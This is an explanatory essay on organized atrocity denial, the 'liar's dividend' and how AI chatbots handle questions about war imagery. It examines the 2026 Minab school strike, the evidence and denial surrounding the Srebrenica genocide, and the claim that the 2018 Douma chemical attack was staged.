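# Lessons from atrocity denial for AI answers about war evidence

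## What is organized denial, and what does a claim of staging assert?

At the start of March 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. He wrote that they were for children who died when a bombing hit their primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike came on 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. When a spokesperson for India's Congress party shared the picture, a lawyer named Shashank Shekhar Jha wrongly replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply drew more than 600,000 views. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the photograph to Araghchi's post, found that Reuters had carried it on 2 March, and matched the burial site to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts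 in the Iranian diaspora were meanwhile calling the photograph AI-generated. That claim was also false, and it contradicted Jha's.

*Organized denial* is a sustained effort by a state, party or network to make people disbelieve or discount a documented atrocity. A *documented atrocity* is mass violence against civilians that courts, official investigations or several independent kinds of evidence have established. Such campaigns often use the *claim of staging*, the assertion that somebody arranged the victims, the scene or the evidence to blame an innocent party. Russian and Syrian officials made that claim about the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Governments accused of killing civilians were giving such replies long before computers could make convincing pictures. People now ask AI chatbots whether a war image is real, and sometimes get a *false dismissal*, an answer that calls authentic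 evidence fake, old or from another place.

One lawyer with a wrong caption is not a campaign, and some denials are true. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) starts from this possibility in *States of Denial*, noting that governments are sometimes justified in saying that an event did not happen, or did not happen as alleged. He adds that most people, lacking evidence either way, assume official denials are lies. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is not evidence about any particular massacre. The definition therefore requires a "documented" atrocity, because someone has to establish that the atrocity happened before anyone can call its rejection organized denial.

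### Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial

Cohen sorts denials by what they reject. *Literal* denial rejects the fact, for example by claiming that there was no massacre or that the witnesses are lying. *Interpretive* denial admits that something happened but gives it another meaning, usually by renaming it. *Implicatory* denial accepts the fact and its usual name but rejects the moral or political consequences that would normally follow.

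Cohen had encountered all these forms of denial at once. In 1990, he and Daphna Golan of the Israeli human rights organization B'Tselem began researching allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. The official and mainstream response included literal denial (it doesn't happen), interpretive denial (something happens, but it is not torture), and implicatory denial (the treatment was morally justified anyway). Cohen elsewhere gives "moderate physical pressure" as an example of the language used in interpretive denial. Critics also called the organization biased or gullible, which doesn't address the evidence but gives people a reason not to look at it.

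Taken together, these replies make no sense, because nobody needs to justify something that never happens. But a campaign of denial does not need a consistent story. It can give different listeners different reasons to stop paying attention, much as "Indonesia" and "AI-generated" were both used to dismiss the same graves.

The forms of denial also need different answers. Satellite images and bodies can refute a literal denial. They are much less useful against an interpretive denial, where people agree that the event happened but dispute what to call it, and they are no use against someone who accepts the facts but says that worse things happen elsewhere.

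Cohen separates private self-deception from official denial, which has the resources of a modern state. Between the two he places cultural denial, in which a society avoids a subject without orders from anyone. The Holocaust denial movement is his example of public, organized denial without a state sponsor. He also describes people who half know something and half do not. So a person who passes on a campaign's claim may well believe it, even if the people who started it did not.

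### Authenticity, occurrence and responsibility

Cohen's scheme describes what a denier is saying. Checking whether the denier is right requires separating three questions that deniers tend to treat as one: whether an item is what people say it is (*authenticity*), whether the event happened (*occurrence*), and who did it (*responsibility*). At Minab, the evidence for each was largely different.

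A real photograph can have a partly wrong caption, so a checker has to know which claim is in dispute. The photograph of the graves was authentic in the sense that mattered to Jha's reply, because it showed Minab and was new. But Araghchi's caption referred to more than 160 "innocent young girls", while the Iranian judiciary's own news agency soon listed 66 boys and 54 girls among the dead, along with teachers and parents.

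The evidence that the strike occurred does not depend on the graves. For Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026), investigators examined more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs. The school was undamaged at 10:23 a.m. on 28 February, and by 4 March its western half was rubble. A forensic pathologist judged that a severed forearm in the footage most likely belonged to a child. Iranian authorities put the number of dead at 168, which Amnesty could not confirm because Iran had shut down the internet and investigators had no access to the site. In June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) put the toll at more than 150, including 120 children. The uncertainty is about how many people the strike killed, not whether it happened.

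Responsibility took longest to establish. On 4 March, DW's *Fact check* (2026) called a video of the ruined school genuine and said in the same entry that the accusations against the United States and Israel could not yet be verified, which was the right answer that day. Amnesty's investigators then identified a missile in footage of the attack as very likely a Tomahawk, a type that only US forces were using in this war. America's top general had already confirmed firing Tomahawks in southern Iran. The evidence had weak points, since the missile on film hit the Revolutionary Guard compound next to the school, and Amnesty could not verify that the fragments shown on Iranian state television came from the school itself. On 9 March, President Trump said "Iran or somebody else" was responsible. By July, an Associated Press investigation, Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four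 months ago* (2026), stated the American role as fact in its headline.

On 3 March, a fake image of mourners bending over long rows of shrouded bodies spread on X as a photograph of the Minab funeral. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, was among those who shared it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, consulted the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu, who found identical portraits on several shrouds and smears where other faces should have been. Malashenko (2026) reports in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* that the account that seems to have posted the image first later admitted to using AI "symbolically" to convey the scale of the tragedy.

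Finding a fake among the images of an event is almost no evidence about whether the event took place, because real atrocities attract illustrators, opportunists and careless sympathizers. A fake would count against the event if fakes were more likely to appear when nothing had happened than when something had, but at Minab somebody made the picture because of the strike. Exposing the fake does remove one item from the evidence, and it is a reason to trust the people who passed it on a little less. If that item had been the only evidence, removing it would leave the question open rather than show that nothing happened. The satellite images, videos and witnesses' accounts from Minab were unaffected.

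A claim of staging goes much further than a claim that one picture is fake. Jha's "Indonesia" was about the origin of a photograph. Someone who says a massacre was staged is answering all three questions at once: the evidence is not what it seems, the event did not happen as described, and the guilty party is whoever arranged the scene. That accusation needs its own evidence, because somebody must have obtained the bodies or the actors, prepared the place and kept the participants quiet. Pointing out an oddity in a photograph does not show that anyone did these things.

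The word "staged" can also mislead by being partly true. Amnesty reports that Iranian officials made bereaved families take part in a single state-run mass funeral, against the religious customs of some of them, and filmed injured children in the ruins of the school for propaganda. In a loose sense, then, the state did stage scenes at Minab, but the children's deaths were real. Saying that officials arranged the deaths is a completely different claim from saying that they arranged the ceremony, even though "staged" can describe both.

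### Standards of proof and legal labels

In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The first finding is about responsibility and the second is about the law. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a *standard of proof*, meaning how sure a body must be before it makes a finding.

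The International Criminal Court applies stricter standards of proof as a case proceeds. Judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, and "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial. To convict, they must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, after the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Civil courts in many countries decide most disputes by an intermediate standard, asking which account is more probable.

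A UN mission cannot convict anyone, so "the UN has proved it" overstates what happened in September, but "the UN merely suspects it" is also wrong. "Reasonable grounds" is a minimum standard, so a body that reports them may hold much stronger evidence, and readers have to look at the evidence to find out. The mission has used the same wording about other conduct in Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes its chair, Sara Hossain, on "reasonable grounds to believe" that Israel committed a war crime when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025. The report that found against Washington also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which makes it hard to dismiss as advocacy for the Iranian government.

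Choosing the legal label is a further step. For Evin, the mission named the crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object. For Minab, it named an indiscriminate attack, even though it concluded that the school building was the intended target, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. The two findings may be compatible, because attackers can aim at a building without knowing what it is. Amnesty International's satellite images show the school inside the military compound in 2013 and walled off, with its own gates, by 2016, and its investigators suspected that American planners had relied on outdated intelligence. What the planners knew doesn't change the deaths, but it can determine whether the strike was a war crime and, if so, which one. Amnesty treated a failure to recognize the school as gross negligence and a serious violation of humanitarian law. If the planners knew the school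 was there and attacked without all feasible precautions, that would be a reckless, indiscriminate attack, which Amnesty said must be investigated as a war crime.

Genocide is the hardest label to establish, because the 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A court can be certain that soldiers killed thousands of civilians and still not find that intent. In Bosnia, international courts ruled that the killings at Srebrenica in July 1995 were genocide. Just Security's *Thirty Years After the Srebrenica Genocide* reports that the scholar Edina Bećirević and others argue the genocide began in 1992 and covered much more of the country. A historian who finds their case unproven is not denying that the earlier killings took place. But someone who admits the Srebrenica killings and denies that they were genocide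 is making an argument that courts have already heard and rejected.

### The liar's dividend

Two American legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019), anticipated much of what happened to the graves photograph. Their paper *Deep Fakes* lists the harms of realistic forged audio and video. Most of these come from people believing forgeries, but the last comes from people doubting genuine recordings. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a wrongdoer caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and is more likely to be believed. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*.

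A wrongdoer can cast doubt on a true recording without forging anything. Chesney and Citron also consider a liar who makes a false recording to contradict a true one, and judge that risky because someone may expose the forgery. Suggesting that the true recording is fake takes almost no effort and carries little risk. They warn that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes. Alimardani and Rigot give an example from Gaza. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in his early twenties, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles. People had learned to treat garbled lettering as a sign of AI, which led them to mistake a real person for a fake.

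The person who benefits from the dividend need not be the one who calls the evidence fake, either. There is no sign that Jha was working for anyone in Washington. Past lying by a source makes it easier to believe that its evidence is fake. Iran's government had spent decades calling evidence of its own violence a foreign fabrication, so when it published a true photograph, many of its opponents were inclined to disbelieve it. Researchers have run experiments to measure how large the dividend is in practice.

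### How a chatbot answers

A person who doubts a war photograph can now ask a chatbot about it, but the chatbot doesn't work the way a fact-checker does. It runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give useful replies. The model retains mostly patterns from that text and has no file of checked facts. Its replies are also partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report on Grok, the chatbot built into X, which hundreds of users had asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Grok's replies included both that the video "likely shows real damage" and that it was "likely not authentic".

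A model's training stops at some date, the *cutoff*, and it has no later information unless someone supplies it. Even accurate training text can therefore go out of date. A model whose training ended in the first week of March 2026 would have learned that nobody had established who hit the school in Minab, which was true then but badly out of date by September.

Many chatbots can search the web for information from after their training cutoff. The software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the reply depends on which pages the search returns and how the model interprets them. A correct page does not guarantee a correct answer. When Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims in circulation, more than one gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks.

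The system turns a picture into numbers that the model can process along with words, so it can describe what is visible, such as earth, rectangular pits and an excavator. But the picture usually does not show when or where it was taken. That information is part of its *provenance*, the record of who made an image, where and when, and how it travelled. It has to come from another source, such as a reverse image search, a map or the photographer. Some AI image generators embed a hidden mark. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Google's detector found one in a picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that an Iranian embassy had published. Finding a mark is good evidence that AI was used, but its absence shows little because many fakes come from tools that do not add one.

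Without provenance, a chatbot tends to judge a video by whether the scene is plausible, and then confuses the same questions that deniers do. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after an alleged Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly told users that the video appeared real and cited reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. That reporting was accurate, but it was evidence about events in the war and did not show that the video was authentic.

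## How was the Srebrenica genocide established, and how is it denied?

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Few massacres have left as much evidence. The governments of Serbia and Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of Bosnia, still reject the courts' findings about the massacre.

The United Nations had declared Srebrenica a "safe area" in 1993. By 1995 roughly 40,000 people lived there, many of them refugees, with a few hundred Dutch peacekeepers to protect them. The *Judgement Summary for Popović et al* (2010), from the trial of seven Bosnian Serb officers at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes what happened next. The Bosnian Serb army attacked on 6 July and took the town on 11 July. Women, children and old people fled to the Dutch base at Potočari,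 while most of the men set off through the woods in a column of ten to fifteen thousand, some of them soldiers, towards territory held by the Bosnian government. At Potočari, soldiers and police put the women and children on buses and held back the men. They captured thousands more from the column. From 13 July they shot their prisoners at a warehouse, a dam, a gravel pit, a farm and other places, and buried them with excavators.

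On the same day, the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, banned the filming and photographing of prisoners. Investigators had to reconstruct the killings mostly from other kinds of evidence.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A few men survived the executions, usually by lying still among the bodies. ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic*, the 2001 trial judgment on a Bosnian Serb general, records their testimony. Two survivors at the Petkovci dam untied each other, crawled into the woods, and watched from a hill in the morning as mechanical loaders collected the dead. Such witnesses can establish that the victims were unarmed captives whom soldiers lined up and shot. They are less reliable on numbers. Survivors thought that 2,000 to 2,500 men had been locked in one school gym, but even the prosecution suggested that the figure was closer to 1,000.

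Some of the killers testified too. Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Serb soldier, pleaded guilty and estimated that his unit shot between 1,000 and 1,200 men at the Branjevo farm on 16 July. A defendant who confesses may hope for a shorter sentence, so his testimony also needed support from other evidence.

American aerial images supplied some of the evidence. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the US ambassador Madeleine Albright brought satellite images to the United Nations on 10 August 1995, less than a month after the killings. The images are most useful for establishing dates. Photographs of Branjevo from 17 July show bodies in a field and an excavator digging. Others show that the ground at Orahovac, another execution site, was disturbed between 5 and 27 July and again in September. Aerial photographs cannot show who lies in a grave or how they died, and these came from a government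 with its own interests in the war. But investigators later found bodies when they dug where the images showed fresh earth.

The tribunal's teams opened 21 graves between 1996 and 2000. Fourteen were primary graves, where the killers first buried their victims, and seven were secondary graves, where they later moved bodies. The teams found at least 448 blindfolds and 423 cloth, string or wire bindings. Of the 1,843 bodies whose sex the experts could determine, one was female. The defence's forensic expert, Zoran Stanković, argued that some of the dead had died in battle, and the judges accepted that they could not rule this out for some of the bodies. Some graves in an area of heavy fighting contained very few blindfolds or bindings.

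The secondary graves are the strongest evidence against the claim that the dead were mostly battle casualties. In the autumn of 1995, the Bosnian Serb army used heavy machinery to open eight of those 14 primary graves and moved bodies to more remote places. Experts matched soil, cartridge cases and strips of cloth between the sites. As the judges pointed out, an army has little reason to make such an effort to hide enemy soldiers who died fighting.

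The machinery also tore the bodies apart, so one man's bones might lie in several graves. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) identifies the dead by comparing DNA from their bones with samples from living relatives. ICMP's *Srebrenica Figures as of 30 June 2026* (2026) counts 7,023 people identified, all but 34 of them by DNA, out of about 8,000 who went missing from Srebrenica and the nearby enclave of Žepa. A match must be at least 99.95% certain. Even if every DNA identification were only that certain, we would expect three or four wrong names, and most matches are far more certain. In 10,788 further reports, ICMP matched separated remains to the same person.

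DNA also confirmed the reburials. Detektor's *DNA Analysis Links Six Graves* (2014) reports the forensic doctor Rifet Kešetović's court testimony that DNA tied the primary grave at the Petkovci dam to five secondary graves in the village of Liplje. Experts in the Krstić case had already used other tests to link the dam to one of the Liplje graves.

A DNA match establishes who a person was, but not how he died. ICMP's total includes remains from 349 surface sites as well as 95 mass graves, and some men in the column died in combat. The tribunal therefore counted the people killed in the executions separately. In 2010 the ICTY judges found that at least 5,336 identified people had been killed in them, and said the number could be as high as 7,826. Citing the 7,023 identifications as proven executions is a mistake that deniers can easily correct.

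Prosecutors relied heavily on intercepted radio and telephone conversations as evidence of planning. Bosnian government soldiers had taped Bosnian Serb officers on unsecured lines and copied the conversations into notebooks. Because the intercepts came from one of the warring parties, the defence attacked them hard, and the prosecution's own military analyst was sceptical at first. Investigators compared transcripts made by different operators who had overheard the same call from different places, and checked the calls against Bosnian Serb army documents. In one call on 16 July, an officer asked for 500 litres of diesel for Colonel Vujadin Popović, and the Zvornik Brigade's records show that 500 litres went to Popović that day.

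Other intercepts need more interpretation. ICTY's *Facts About Srebrenica* describes a call on 15 July in which Colonel Ljubiša Beara complained to Krstić that he still had 3,500 "parcels" to "distribute". Prosecutors used other calls to show that "parcels" meant prisoners and "distribute" meant kill. That reading is convincing, but unlike the diesel records, it depends on decoding slang.

In June 2005, prosecutors at the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president, played a video of the Scorpions, a Serbian paramilitary unit. It shows members of the unit tormenting and then shooting six Bosnian Muslim men and teenagers whose hands are tied. The Serbian government condemned the killings, and the country's war crimes prosecutor soon detained several suspects. The video proves six murders, but by itself it cannot show how many people died elsewhere or that anyone in Belgrade ordered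 the killings. It is very hard to argue that the victims' side staged the video, because one of the Scorpions filmed it.

Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. Survivors might exaggerate, but they had no control over American cameras. The Bosnian army might have invented an intercepted telephone call, but it would have needed a matching entry in its enemy's fuel records. A forger could conceivably have filled a grave with bodies from somewhere else, but those bones would not match the DNA of thousands of relatives of the missing. Much of the forgery would also have had to take place in the summer and autumn of 1995, years before anyone could identify bodies by DNA on this scale. The people who held the evidence included Bosnian soldiers, Bosnian Serb clerks, American analysts, bereaved families and confessed killers. They had no common interest, and some had been shooting at each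 other. The ICTY judges wrote that they could not imagine anyone manufacturing so much checkable detail in the intercepts alone.

The judges also rejected some of the prosecution's claims. They found that soldiers had executed prisoners at the Jadar River and in the Cerska valley, but that the evidence did not show that Krstić's corps had taken part in either. So the court treated whether the killings happened and who was responsible as separate questions, even though it went on to convict Krstić.

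### What the courts decided

In 2001 the trial judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had probably executed 7,000 to 8,000 men, and convicted Krstić of genocide. In 2004 the appeal judges upheld the finding that genocide had taken place but reduced his conviction to aiding and abetting it. In 2010 the judges in the Popović case also found that genocide had taken place, after considering evidence from 315 witnesses. According to ICMP, the tribunal tried 20 people over Srebrenica and convicted 16.

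The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled in 2007 that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide in Srebrenica and had failed to co-operate fully with the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (*Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*). It did not find that the Serbian state had committed the genocide. People misreport this judgment as either convicting Serbia of genocide or clearing it.

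### From admission back to denial

Denial started in July 1995, the month of the killings, when the Bosnian Serb authorities described the operation as purely military (Gerstein and Karčić, *The United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Srebrenica*). In 2002 a Republika Srpska government bureau published a report denying that any massacre had taken place.

Two years later the same government reversed itself. Its commission reported in June 2004 that "many thousands" had been killed in serious violation of international humanitarian law, and named 32 new mass graves. The admission is unusually good evidence because it came from the side with the most reason to avoid making it. But the authorities revised the report in 2010, and Republika Srpska's parliament disavowed it in 2018. Evidence of the killings had grown since 2004, so new facts do not explain the change.

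Milorad Dodik, who has led Republika Srpska for much of this period, changed his position similarly. He once said, "I know perfectly well what happened: genocide happened in Srebrenica." He has since said that it "did not happen", and has called it a "fabricated myth" and "the greatest deception of the 20th century". Calling it a deception comes close to claiming that it was staged, though he does not say here who arranged what. His wording is also conveniently vague, because someone who believes that nobody died can take "myth" literally, while Dodik, who at other times laments the killings, can say that he was disputing only the word "genocide".

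In 2019 Dodik's government set up an international commission under Gideon Greif, an Israeli historian of the Holocaust. Its report came out in 2021. In the opinion piece *30 years after*, the Bosnian journalist and activist Hodžić says that the commission played down the death toll, described many victims as combatants and accused the tribunal of bias and fabrication. Dodik sent copies of the report to Russia, China and right-wing politicians in the European Parliament.

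Spaić (2026) recounts in *Just asking questons?* that Menachem Rosensaft of the World Jewish Congress called the report "an embarrassment to scholarship". Rosensaft also complained that the commission had accepted the writings of deniers without question and ignored the historians and lawyers who had reached opposite conclusions. Readers can check this complaint by looking at whose work the report cites and whose arguments it answers.

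After the criticism, and after Germany's president dropped a plan to give him a medal, Greif said his earlier public statements about the number of victims had been a mistake and that he now accepted "around 8,000". He did not withdraw the report's wider conclusions or his rejection of the genocide label. A historian who corrects such a basic figure would normally re-examine the conclusions too.

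Spaić sees the commission as an example of a shift that the Holocaust historian Deborah Lipstadt has described, in which deniers stop asserting that nothing happened and start asking questions, such as whether the death tolls were inflated or whether there should be another commission. Lipstadt calls the result a "non-existent 'debate'" that only the deniers regard as a debate.

She has a point, but a careless reader could use it to dismiss any awkward question. People can ask each of these questions honestly, and a scholarly tone doesn't show whether they have. A better sign is how the questioner treats the answers. When Stanković suggested that some bodies belonged to men killed in battle, the judges examined the point and partly accepted it, and he accepted that competent people had carried out the exhumations. Nobody can have that kind of exchange with someone who raises the same point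 twenty years later as though no court had considered it.

### The tactics, and what the counts show

Disputing the death toll is one of the oldest tactics of denial. Detektor (2020), reporting on a study of denial, says that Dodik and other leaders often cite totals as low as 2,000 and offer conspiracy theories to explain the difference from the established toll. By the time of the Krstić judgment, experts had counted at least 2,028 bodies, and investigators knew of 18 more graves that they had not yet opened. Whether or not deniers took their figure from that count, it is roughly the total they would get by ignoring every grave opened since.

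Deniers also claim that the victims were soldiers. This is persuasive partly because the column did include armed men, some of whom died fighting. But killing a captured soldier is also a war crime, so nobody has to prove that every victim was a civilian. The blindfolds and bindings show that many of the dead were prisoners, and the graves also held severely disabled men.

Claims of a foreign conspiracy target the people who collected the evidence. Deniers call the tribunal an anti-Serb court and present each act of remembrance as an attack on all Serbs. When the UN General Assembly created a day of commemoration in 2024, the governments of Serbia and Republika Srpska complained that the resolution branded Serbs a "genocidal nation". Gerstein and Karčić point out that the text does not contain the word "Serb" and treats guilt as individual.

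Some people accept the killings and reject only the word "genocide". Others celebrate the killers, with murals of Mladić, a student dormitory named after the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, and a football chant of "knife, wire, Srebrenica", which makes sense only if the massacre happened. A single movement uses all of these tactics, which range from literal denial to implicatory denial in Cohen's terms.

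The Srebrenica Memorial Center, which looks after the cemetery and archive at Potočari, has been counting incidents of genocide denial since 2020. Its researchers go through media coverage and public statements in Bosnia, Serbia and neighbouring countries, and record and categorise each case. Their twelve-month counting periods do not match calendar years, so the *Srebrenica Genocide Denial Report 2021* (2021) covers May 2020 to April 2021.

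The totals have varied widely. The center recorded 234 cases in its 2021 report and 693 in the next. After a sharp fall in 2023, the figure rose to 305 in 2024, then dropped to 99 in 2025. N1's *Srebrenica Memorial Center releases 2026 Report documenting surge in genocide denial cases* (2026) gives the latest total as 149. Of these, 94 rejected the genocide outright and 23 played it down or compared it with other crimes. Another 21 supported the perpetrators without mentioning the genocide, nine accepted the atrocities but disputed the legal label, and two were celebrations.

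The center counts statements, so this series doesn't measure how many people deny the genocide or how many the denials reach. A few busy sources can move the total, and the Serbian tabloid *Informer* alone accounted for 24 of the 149 cases. Events can move it too, and the 2024 rise coincided with the UN debate. In Global Voices' *The Srebrenica Memorial Center's fight against genocide deniers* (2025), Edin Ikanović, one of the center's researchers, said the monitoring had left out television and social media, where one would expect to find a lot of denial. The 2026 report discusses online posts but warns that people often delete them before anyone can archive them.

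The effect of the law is also uncertain. In 2021 Valentin Inzko, the international official who then oversaw Bosnia's peace agreement, made genocide denial a crime there, and Ikanović says the center recorded more cases and more deniers before the change than after it. Some of those people may have gone quiet without changing their minds. The record total of 693 cases covers the year Inzko introduced the law, although 476 of them came from Serbia, where it does not apply. In a count limited to the Serbian authorities, the Youth Initiative for Human Rights found at least 30 denials of the Srebrenica genocide in 2025.

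Outright denial made up 64% of cases in the 2022 report and 63% in 2026, although Spaić writes that denial now "rarely insists that the genocide never happened" and more often uses the language of debate. Both could be true if "rejecting the genocide" includes people who admit to some killings, but the category names leave that unclear.

Iva Vukušić, a historian at Utrecht University who has studied the Scorpions video, thinks that most deniers admit to some killings. She told Harikrishna, in *‘Genocide denial is often a state project’*, that evidence limits what people can deny but doesn't end denial, an idea she credits to the American legal scholar Diane Orentlicher. Even in the most nationalistic circles in Serbia, she says, nobody now claims that nothing happened. Instead, they say that it wasn't genocide or that the victims deserved it.

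The history mostly fits her argument. Republika Srpska could publish a report in 2002 denying any massacre, but some twenty years later the head of its own commission, under heavy criticism, accepted a death toll of around 8,000. Political pressure also mattered. Serbia was seeking to join the European Union when its parliament condemned the "crime" at Srebrenica in 2010, and Gerstein and Karčić say that parliament acted under EU pressure. Republika Srpska withdrew its own admission when the evidence was stronger than ever. It seems that evidence makes some lies too embarrassing to tell, but whether anyone in power will tell the truth depends on politics.

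Vukušić more or less agrees, saying that no court or archive can defeat denial by itself if a country's leaders are promoting it. She also warns that a UN funding crisis may take the tribunal's archive offline. That would leave the denials on the web and make much of the evidence against them harder to find.

### The objection to the word "genocide"

Krstić's lawyers made a serious, detailed argument that the Srebrenica killings were not genocide, and some legal scholars have raised similar doubts. The argument depends on the meaning of two words in the Genocide Convention's definition, "destroy" and "part".

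Courts have long held that the targeted part of a group must be substantial. The men killed at Srebrenica were roughly half of one percent of about 1.4 million Bosnian Muslims. The defence said the trial judges had avoided this problem by comparing in stages, treating the men as a substantial part of Srebrenica's Muslims, and Srebrenica's Muslims as a substantial part of Bosnia's. It argued that, with enough stages, almost any group of victims would qualify as substantial.

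The argument about "destroy" is stronger. The Convention covers physical or biological destruction, and driving people out of their homes is a different crime. Bosnian Serb forces had control of some 25,000 women, children and old people and sent them to Muslim-held territory. The argument is that they would not have let most of the community live if they had meant to destroy it. On this view, the army expelled a population and murdered the men it saw as possible soldiers, which were terrible crimes but not genocide.

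The appeal judges replied in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004) that the relevant part of the group was the whole Muslim community of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people. That was under 3% of Bosnia's Muslims, but the judges did not rely on size alone. They also considered that the town had great strategic importance, that it was the most visible of the UN's safe areas, and that its people were the only Muslims within reach of the forces that attacked it. They treated the killing of the men as evidence of intent to destroy the whole community, and admitted that the trial court had sometimes worded this badly.

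As evidence of intent to destroy the community, the judges pointed out that the dead made up about a fifth of it and included boys, old men and disabled people, which counts against a purely military motive. The planners knew the killings would threaten the community's survival, because women whose husbands were officially missing could not remarry and have more children. Expelling the survivors removed any remaining chance that the community would re-form. Killing the women and children as well would have been much harder to hide while UN troops were present, and the law does not require a perpetrator to choose the most efficient method.

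The expulsion is still the weakest point in this reasoning. The judges conceded that it "could be consistent" with the defence's account. Elsewhere in the judgment, they said that when prosecutors infer a defendant's state of mind from the evidence, that inference must be the only reasonable one. A critic can fairly ask whether genocide was the only reasonable explanation of what the army did. The judges answered that the scale of the killing, the planners' knowledge of its effects and the expulsion had to be considered together. Other judges have since reached the same finding with more evidence, so the legal question is settled, though scholars can still argue that the courts were wrong.

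That argument is only about intent. Krstić's lawyers did not dispute that Bosnian Serb forces had killed a large number of Bosnian Muslim men, and Krstić did not contest the evidence from the mass graves. Their objection does not support the claims that only 2,000 people died or that the victims died in battle.

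## How was the claim that the Douma chemical attack was staged tested?

Douma is a town about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. By April 2018 it was the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, a district that Syrian government forces had besieged for five years. On the evening of 7 April, during a heavy bombardment, activists filmed dead men, women and children in an apartment building in the town, some with foam around their mouths. Unlike Krstić's lawyers, Syria and Russia denied that the attack had happened, and said that rebels and rescue workers had staged a chemical attack.

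The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, investigated twice. Its fact-finding mission could say whether an attack had happened but not who was behind it. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. A second team then looked for the perpetrator. Its report, OPCW (2023), concluded, again on reasonable grounds, that the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town from one or more helicopters, and that gas from one of the cylinders had killed 43 people, all of whom the investigators could name.

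### Earlier chemical attacks in Syria

New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* counts more than 300 chemical attacks in the Syrian war. The deadliest came on 21 August 2013, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit several parts of Ghouta and reportedly killed hundreds of people. UN inspectors found "clear and convincing evidence" of the sarin but did not say who had fired the rockets. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Sheikhoun, a town in north-western Syria. By then a joint UN-OPCW body had the power to name culprits. It blamed the Syrian government for that attack and two chlorine attacks, and Islamic State for two sulfur mustard attacks. Russia called the body a tool against the Syrian government and vetoed the renewal of its mandate, so OPCW members outvoted Russia and set up the team that later investigated Douma.

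Before its Douma report, that team had attributed four other attacks to Syrian forces. Two of them, at Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018, involved chlorine cylinders like those in Douma, dropped from the same type of helicopter. Given this record, a helicopter attack was a fairly ordinary explanation before anyone had tested a sample, though the record cannot establish what happened on 7 April.

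### The claim and how it spread

Russian officers visited the apartment building on 9 April, and a Russian military centre announced the same day that its representatives had found no sign of chemical weapons or of anyone affected by them. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed "irrefutable evidence that this was another staged event". The Syrian government accused armed groups and the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers who worked in rebel areas, of faking the attack with Western help. The OPCW's inspectors did not get into the building until 21 April, so both governments had announced their conclusion well before the sampling began.

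The United States, Britain and France did not wait for the inspectors either, and bombed Syrian military sites on 14 April. Douma was one of only two chemical attacks in the war that led to Western airstrikes. New Lines Magazine gives this as the main reason that campaigners against such strikes took up Douma as a cause.

Late in April, the Syrian authorities sent a group of witnesses, including medics from Douma, through Moscow to The Hague, where they spoke at an open session for OPCW members. Russia had said that witnesses would show the footage was fabricated, as Abou Rahal (2024) recounts in *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony*. At an informal Security Council meeting in January 2020, Russia presented more witnesses, who said they had seen bodies being brought into the building. Bellingcat objects in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 3* that nobody interviewed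 by journalists or OPCW investigators soon after the attack had mentioned this.

The accounts denying a chemical attack were inconsistent with each other. Medics interviewed by Russia's defence ministry soon after the attack mentioned only ordinary injuries, such as fractures and gunshot wounds. A doctor whom the journalist Robert Fisk met in Douma blamed a lack of oxygen, which Fisk linked to dust. Later accounts claimed that people had brought in the bodies from elsewhere. Russia wrote to the United Nations in May 2019 that it did not dispute that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and in 2021 Syria referred to them as "the two chlorine cylinders".

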